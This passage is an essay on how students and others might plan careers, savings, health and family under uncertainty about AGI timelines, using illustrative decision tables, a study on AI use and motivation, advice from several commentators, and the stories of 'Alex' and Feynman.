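| | AI doesn't overtake the thesis | AI overtakes the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 10 | 3 |
| Hospital job | 4 | 5 |

The job is worth slightly more in the second column because a hospital with better systems would have more for the student to do. If p is the chance of being overtaken, the doctorate is worth 10 − 7p on average and the job is worth 4 + p. The two are equal when p is 75%, the *break-even probability*. Below that probability, the doctorate is the better choice.

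With an 80% chance of losing the discovery, the job scores slightly higher than the doctorate, 4.8 to 4.4. But if the student mainly wants hospitals to use the algorithm, the relevant chance is 48%, and the doctorate scores higher, 6.6 to 4.5.

Now suppose the student values the study itself, so that the doctorate is worth 5 even if AI overtakes the thesis. The doctorate is then better than the job unless AI is certain to overtake the thesis, in which case the two are equal. This student can choose without knowing whether AGI will come in 2028 or 2045.

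Being able to leave also helps. Dropping out of a doctorate is usually easier than getting into one, and a student whose thesis was overtaken in 2029 might still be able to take the hospital job. If that raised the value of an overtaken doctorate from 3 to 4, the break-even probability would rise from 75% to about 86%.

The scores are at least as uncertain as the forecasts. If the doctorate were worth 8 at best instead of 10, the break-even probability would fall to 67%. It makes sense to write the scores down before reading another forecast, because someone who already wants to quit can easily justify giving the doctorate a 2.

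### Does working with AI spoil the work?

A score of 5 for an overtaken doctorate depends on the student still enjoying the work and learning from it while using AI every day. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested part of this in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. In four experiments with more than 3,500 people, some participants used ChatGPT for a short task, such as writing a post or a performance review, and others did the task alone. Everyone then did a different task without AI.

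People produced better work with ChatGPT, but when they then worked alone, they did no better than people who hadn't used it. After switching to unaided work, their intrinsic motivation fell by about 11% on average and their boredom rose by about 20%, although they felt more in control. The tasks took minutes and participants had no particular reason to care about them, so the results may not apply to someone who has chosen to work on a question for five years. But they suggest that a student who alternates between AI and unaided work could come to dislike the unaided work, where much of the learning happens.

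A September 2026 MIT report warned that AI was causing "cognitive surrender" among students and giving them the illusion of learning, according to The Straits Times' *An MIT report warns AI is causing ‘cognitive surrender’* (2026). If the student lets AI do the thinking, an overtaken doctorate is worth closer to 3 than to 5. Before accepting the place, the student could try a month of research with AI, then see whether they can explain the results to a friend.

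### Four futures

"Overtaken" covers different situations. AI might find the algorithm while hospitals still want people who understand it, or nobody might need to work. The next table separates these situations, again with illustrative numbers. The last column is the doctorate's advantage over the job, multiplied by the chance of that future.

| Future | Chance | Doctorate | Hospital job | Effect on the choice |
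|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: the student finishes first | 20% | 10 | 4 | +1.2 |
| Gradual automation: AI finds the algorithm, but hospitals still hire experts | 50% | 6 | 5 | +0.5 |
| Fast automation, with the wealth shared | 20% | 3 | 4 | −0.2 |
| Catastrophe before 2032 | 10% | 1 | 2 | −0.1 |

The doctorate now scores higher, 5.7 to 4.3, even though the chance that AI makes the discovery first is still 80%. In the earlier calculation, the doctorate was worth 3 whenever AI overtook it. Here it is worth 6 under gradual automation because it still leads to a job the student wants. If that 6 were a 3, the two options would be almost equal, so the 6 is the number most worth checking. The student can check it by asking people who run hospital imaging departments whom they would hire if good algorithms were free.

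Slow progress has only a 20% chance but affects the choice most. In *Personal AI Planning*, jefftk (2024) gives a general reason for this. He expects very capable AI to make things either very good or very bad, and in both cases his private decisions would make little difference. Those decisions matter most if AI turns out to be about as important as the internet. So he saves for retirement and books dance gigs a year ahead, even though he expects serious changes within two to five years and plans for them in his job detecting pathogens.

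The job becomes the better choice only if the chance of catastrophe before 2032 exceeds about 62%, assuming the other three futures keep the same relative chances.

The risk matters more in deciding how soon a project's rewards should come. With a 3% chance of catastrophe each year, a reward keeps 97% of its expected value if it comes after one year, 86% after five and 54% after 20. A project that is enjoyable from the first month therefore loses less expected value than one that is miserable until it leads to a professorship at 45. For the same reason, the student might prefer a supervisor they like to a more famous one.

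### Advice on degrees, savings, health and children

In *How not to lose your job to AI* (2025), the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours advised caution about starting long training such as a PhD or medicine. It made exceptions for people who can do useful work while they study, who expect slower AI progress or who lack other options, and thought that real expertise might become more valuable. The cancer student meets at least the first exception if the first year produces a report that a hospital can use. The caution is less convincing for medicine, because the training would lose money only if doctors' extra pay disappeared soon after they qualified.

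80,000 Hours recommended that most people already at college finish, and usually warned against dropping out without an offer of paid work. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd said in May 2026 that a student who could go into consulting shouldn't become a plumber instead, because the gap in pay is still large and might take a long time to close. For someone undecided between college and a trade, he thinks the case for the trade is stronger than it used to be.

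Todd also described three scenarios: AGI by about 2030, automated AI research only in the early 2030s, or a plateau that could last decades. He thinks most people shouldn't plan as if it were "three years or nothing". A first-year undergraduate may not have graduated by 2029, but after ten years in government they might be ten or a hundred times better able to help. If the figure is ten, building up experience is the better bet unless the student is more than 90% sure that AGI will come early, even assuming the experience would then be wasted. Todd adds that help may count for more in the shortest scenario because fewer people are prepared for it, which would lower that threshold. His argument is about how to do the most good, so someone who just wants a satisfying career can give it less weight.

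Advice about specific skills goes out of date quickly. In 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* recommended learning to code over learning most other things. Two years later, 80,000 Hours, which had told people to learn to code a decade earlier, thought that spending a month or two learning might have become more valuable and spending several years less valuable.

The advice on money differs more. Elon Musk predicted that AI would create such abundance that within a decade or two nobody would need to save for retirement. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, disagreed, though she called herself an AI optimist. She argued that people save to hedge against an uncertain future, and that Musk doesn't know what will happen either.

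There is a better argument for spending more now. If AI goes well, everyone will be so much richer that $5,000 will add far less to a person's life in 2040 than spending it on a family trip to Italy would today. If AI goes badly, the family may not be able to take the trip in 2040. But invested money could grow enormously if AI makes companies far more productive, and nobody knows what it will buy by then.

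Both sides of that argument focus on extreme futures. If automation is gradual, wages might fall while people still have to pay rent, and savings would be most useful then. Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, recommends a large buffer for this reason. Mowshowitz would keep saving most of what he would have saved without AI, and notes that Americans who need their retirement money early lose only 10% of it, plus tax. He advises against debt other than a mortgage, whereas Todd thinks long-term fixed-rate loans could pay off in an AI boom. jefftk prefers to keep his money accessible and suspects that his solar panels were a mistake. Six months' living costs in an ordinary account would also let the student leave the doctorate if it went wrong.

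None of this is a good reason for anyone to neglect their health. If AI leads to much better medicine, a 30-year-old who dies on a motorcycle may lose far more than the 50 years they could otherwise expect. If it doesn't, people who are 30 now will still need their knees at 60. Some treatments can wait, though. jefftk is a bit more willing to put up with his painful wrists than to accept discomfort now for a long-term improvement, since a better treatment might arrive. Waiting seems reasonable if a condition is stable, but dangerous if it gets worse.

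Mowshowitz favors having children, even though he thinks advanced AI would very likely destroy everything of value. He would rather exist for a while than not at all, and thinks his children would too. jefftk thinks a couple might reasonably have children earlier or later than they had planned, depending partly on how much they want distant rewards, such as grandchildren, and how they would feel if they never became parents. One argument for waiting is that fertility medicine will improve so much in the 2030s that having a baby in one's forties will be routine. Someone who waits for that reason may be unable to have children if the forecast is wrong, while someone who has a child at 34 loses much less if it is right.

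These advisers disagree partly about dates, but more about which future a person should prepare for. Todd says it may not matter whether a job will still exist in 40 years, because by then people will probably be either dead or living in a society a hundred times richer. His interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, points out that this assumes somebody will have dealt with inequality. Someone who doubts this will happen has more reason to save.

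### How people have changed their plans

*Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI* (Stillman, 2026) reports on an August survey by CNBC and SurveyMonkey, which found that nearly one in three college students are changing their career plans because of AI. These students don't necessarily think long training is pointless. Someone who switches from computer science to nursing because of AI will still spend years studying.

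One in seven American parents has already cut back on saving for college because of fears about AI and jobs, as Prior (2026) reports in *One In Seven American Parents Has Already Slashed College Savings*. A family that stops putting away $200 a month when a child is ten will have $19,200 less when the child turns 18, before counting any returns, and may have to borrow if the child wants to go to college. A family that keeps saving can spend the money on something else if the child doesn't go, although it may owe tax and a penalty on the growth if the money is in an American college savings account.

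The doctoral students in Jiang Yifan's article for Huxiu mostly left academia to do similar work elsewhere. One graduated from Peking University in July with four others, and four of the five went to companies that build large AI models. The companies offered higher pay and better equipment. An intern at a big technology company could use 80 graphics cards, compared with eight in a university laboratory. So the rising dropout rate that one interviewee described doesn't measure how many students had decided that research was pointless.

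Before AI, the threat of nuclear war led some people to stop saving for retirement. According to Mowshowitz, employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy during the Cold War, did not pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He thinks this was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the world came to nuclear war. But an analyst who was 30 in 1960 turned 65 in 1995 and needed a pension.

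### Alex and Feynman

*Impending AGI doesn't make everything else unimportant*, by a psychotherapist who helps people working on AI safety, tells the story of Alex, a machine-learning researcher at a company developing anti-ageing drugs. Alex concludes that his work is useless because AGI will either destroy humanity or find much better drugs than his company can. He has enough investments to live on, so he quits. The story reads more like an illustration than a case record, so it can't show how common his problem is.

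Then he applies the same reasoning to the rest of his life. He used to run because it felt good and because it would keep him healthy. Without the second reason he has to force himself, and soon he stays at home and watches Netflix. He used to listen to educational podcasts on his runs, so he stops listening to those too. One day, while flossing, he wonders why he should care what his teeth will be like in 20 years.

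Alex treated a forecast as certain. He considered only two of the four futures in the table and left out slow progress and gradual automation, in which his drugs might help people for years. He also forgot some of his own reasons, such as how good he felt after a run, which didn't depend on what happens in 2045.

The therapist thinks that a sense of meaninglessness causes depression. Depression may also cause a sense of meaninglessness, since a person who is already depressed will find an argument for giving up more convincing. A forecast about drug research is a reason to reconsider a job in that field. If it also seems like a reason to stop exercising and seeing friends, the person should talk to a doctor or therapist before making any large decision about work.

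Alex recovers by doing things that bring benefits soon. He makes peace with his brother after they fought over their mother's inheritance, and he helps homeless people find work and housing. The therapist had also worked with people dying of cancer, who had far less time left than most AI forecasts allow. Some of them found a great deal of meaning in preparing their families for life without them.

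One reader objected that AI creates a problem these patients didn't have. The reader imagines painters watching through a glass wall as robots paint better and faster every month, until even the painters prefer the robots' pictures. Having little time left is different from doing work that nobody wants. Volunteering solves Alex's problem only because the homeless people he helps still need somebody.

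The same essay opens with the physicist Richard Feynman, who had worked on the atomic bomb. Sitting in a New York restaurant after Hiroshima, he calculated how much of the city a similar bomb would destroy. When he saw people building a bridge or a road, he thought they were crazy, because it was "so useless". Another reader supplied the rest of the passage, in which Feynman, looking back almost forty years later, admits that he was wrong and is glad that the builders went ahead.

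Feynman's failed prediction about the bomb is very weak evidence against today's forecasts about AI, which is a different technology, and people can laugh at his prediction now only because the war didn't happen. A bomb also destroys only if somebody uses it, while companies are trying to build AGI as fast as they can. And his story doesn't apply to a student who fears being overtaken by AI, because Feynman feared only that new bridges would be destroyed, not that a machine would build better ones.

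The bridge would have been worth building even if Feynman's fears had been reasonable. Suppose there was a 2% chance each year of a war that would destroy it. The chance of such a war within 40 years would have been 55%, but on average the bridge would still have carried traffic for about 27 of those years. Feynman concluded that the bridge was useless because it might not last, and Alex made the same mistake about his drugs.

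Mowshowitz has a good test for this kind of overconfidence. He asks people who want to borrow money until 2033, because they expect the world to end first, what they will do if it doesn't. Someone who drops out, stops saving or lets friendships lapse could ask themselves the same question. Mowshowitz had seen people in his circle act on earlier alarming beliefs that made little sense, and he thinks they held those beliefs largely because everyone around them did. Someone who can't say what evidence would move their predicted date by five years may have picked it up the same way.

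People can also make the opposite mistake and rush into work they don't value because it seems urgent or safe. They may find it hard to tell in advance what they will value, since interest sometimes comes later. Todd's example is Jess Whittlestone, who wanted to continue in philosophy, tried government policy instead, and eventually led AI policy at a British think tank, where she finds the work very interesting. He says people can move into work on AI risks within months, often through a short course or a fellowship. Either would let them find out quickly whether they value the work. But Mowshowitz warns that people who go into AI to make it safer usually end up helping to make it more powerful. Someone who dreads each day of a three-month fellowship, and stays only because AGI might arrive in 2029, should consider how they would feel about the job if AGI arrived in 2040.
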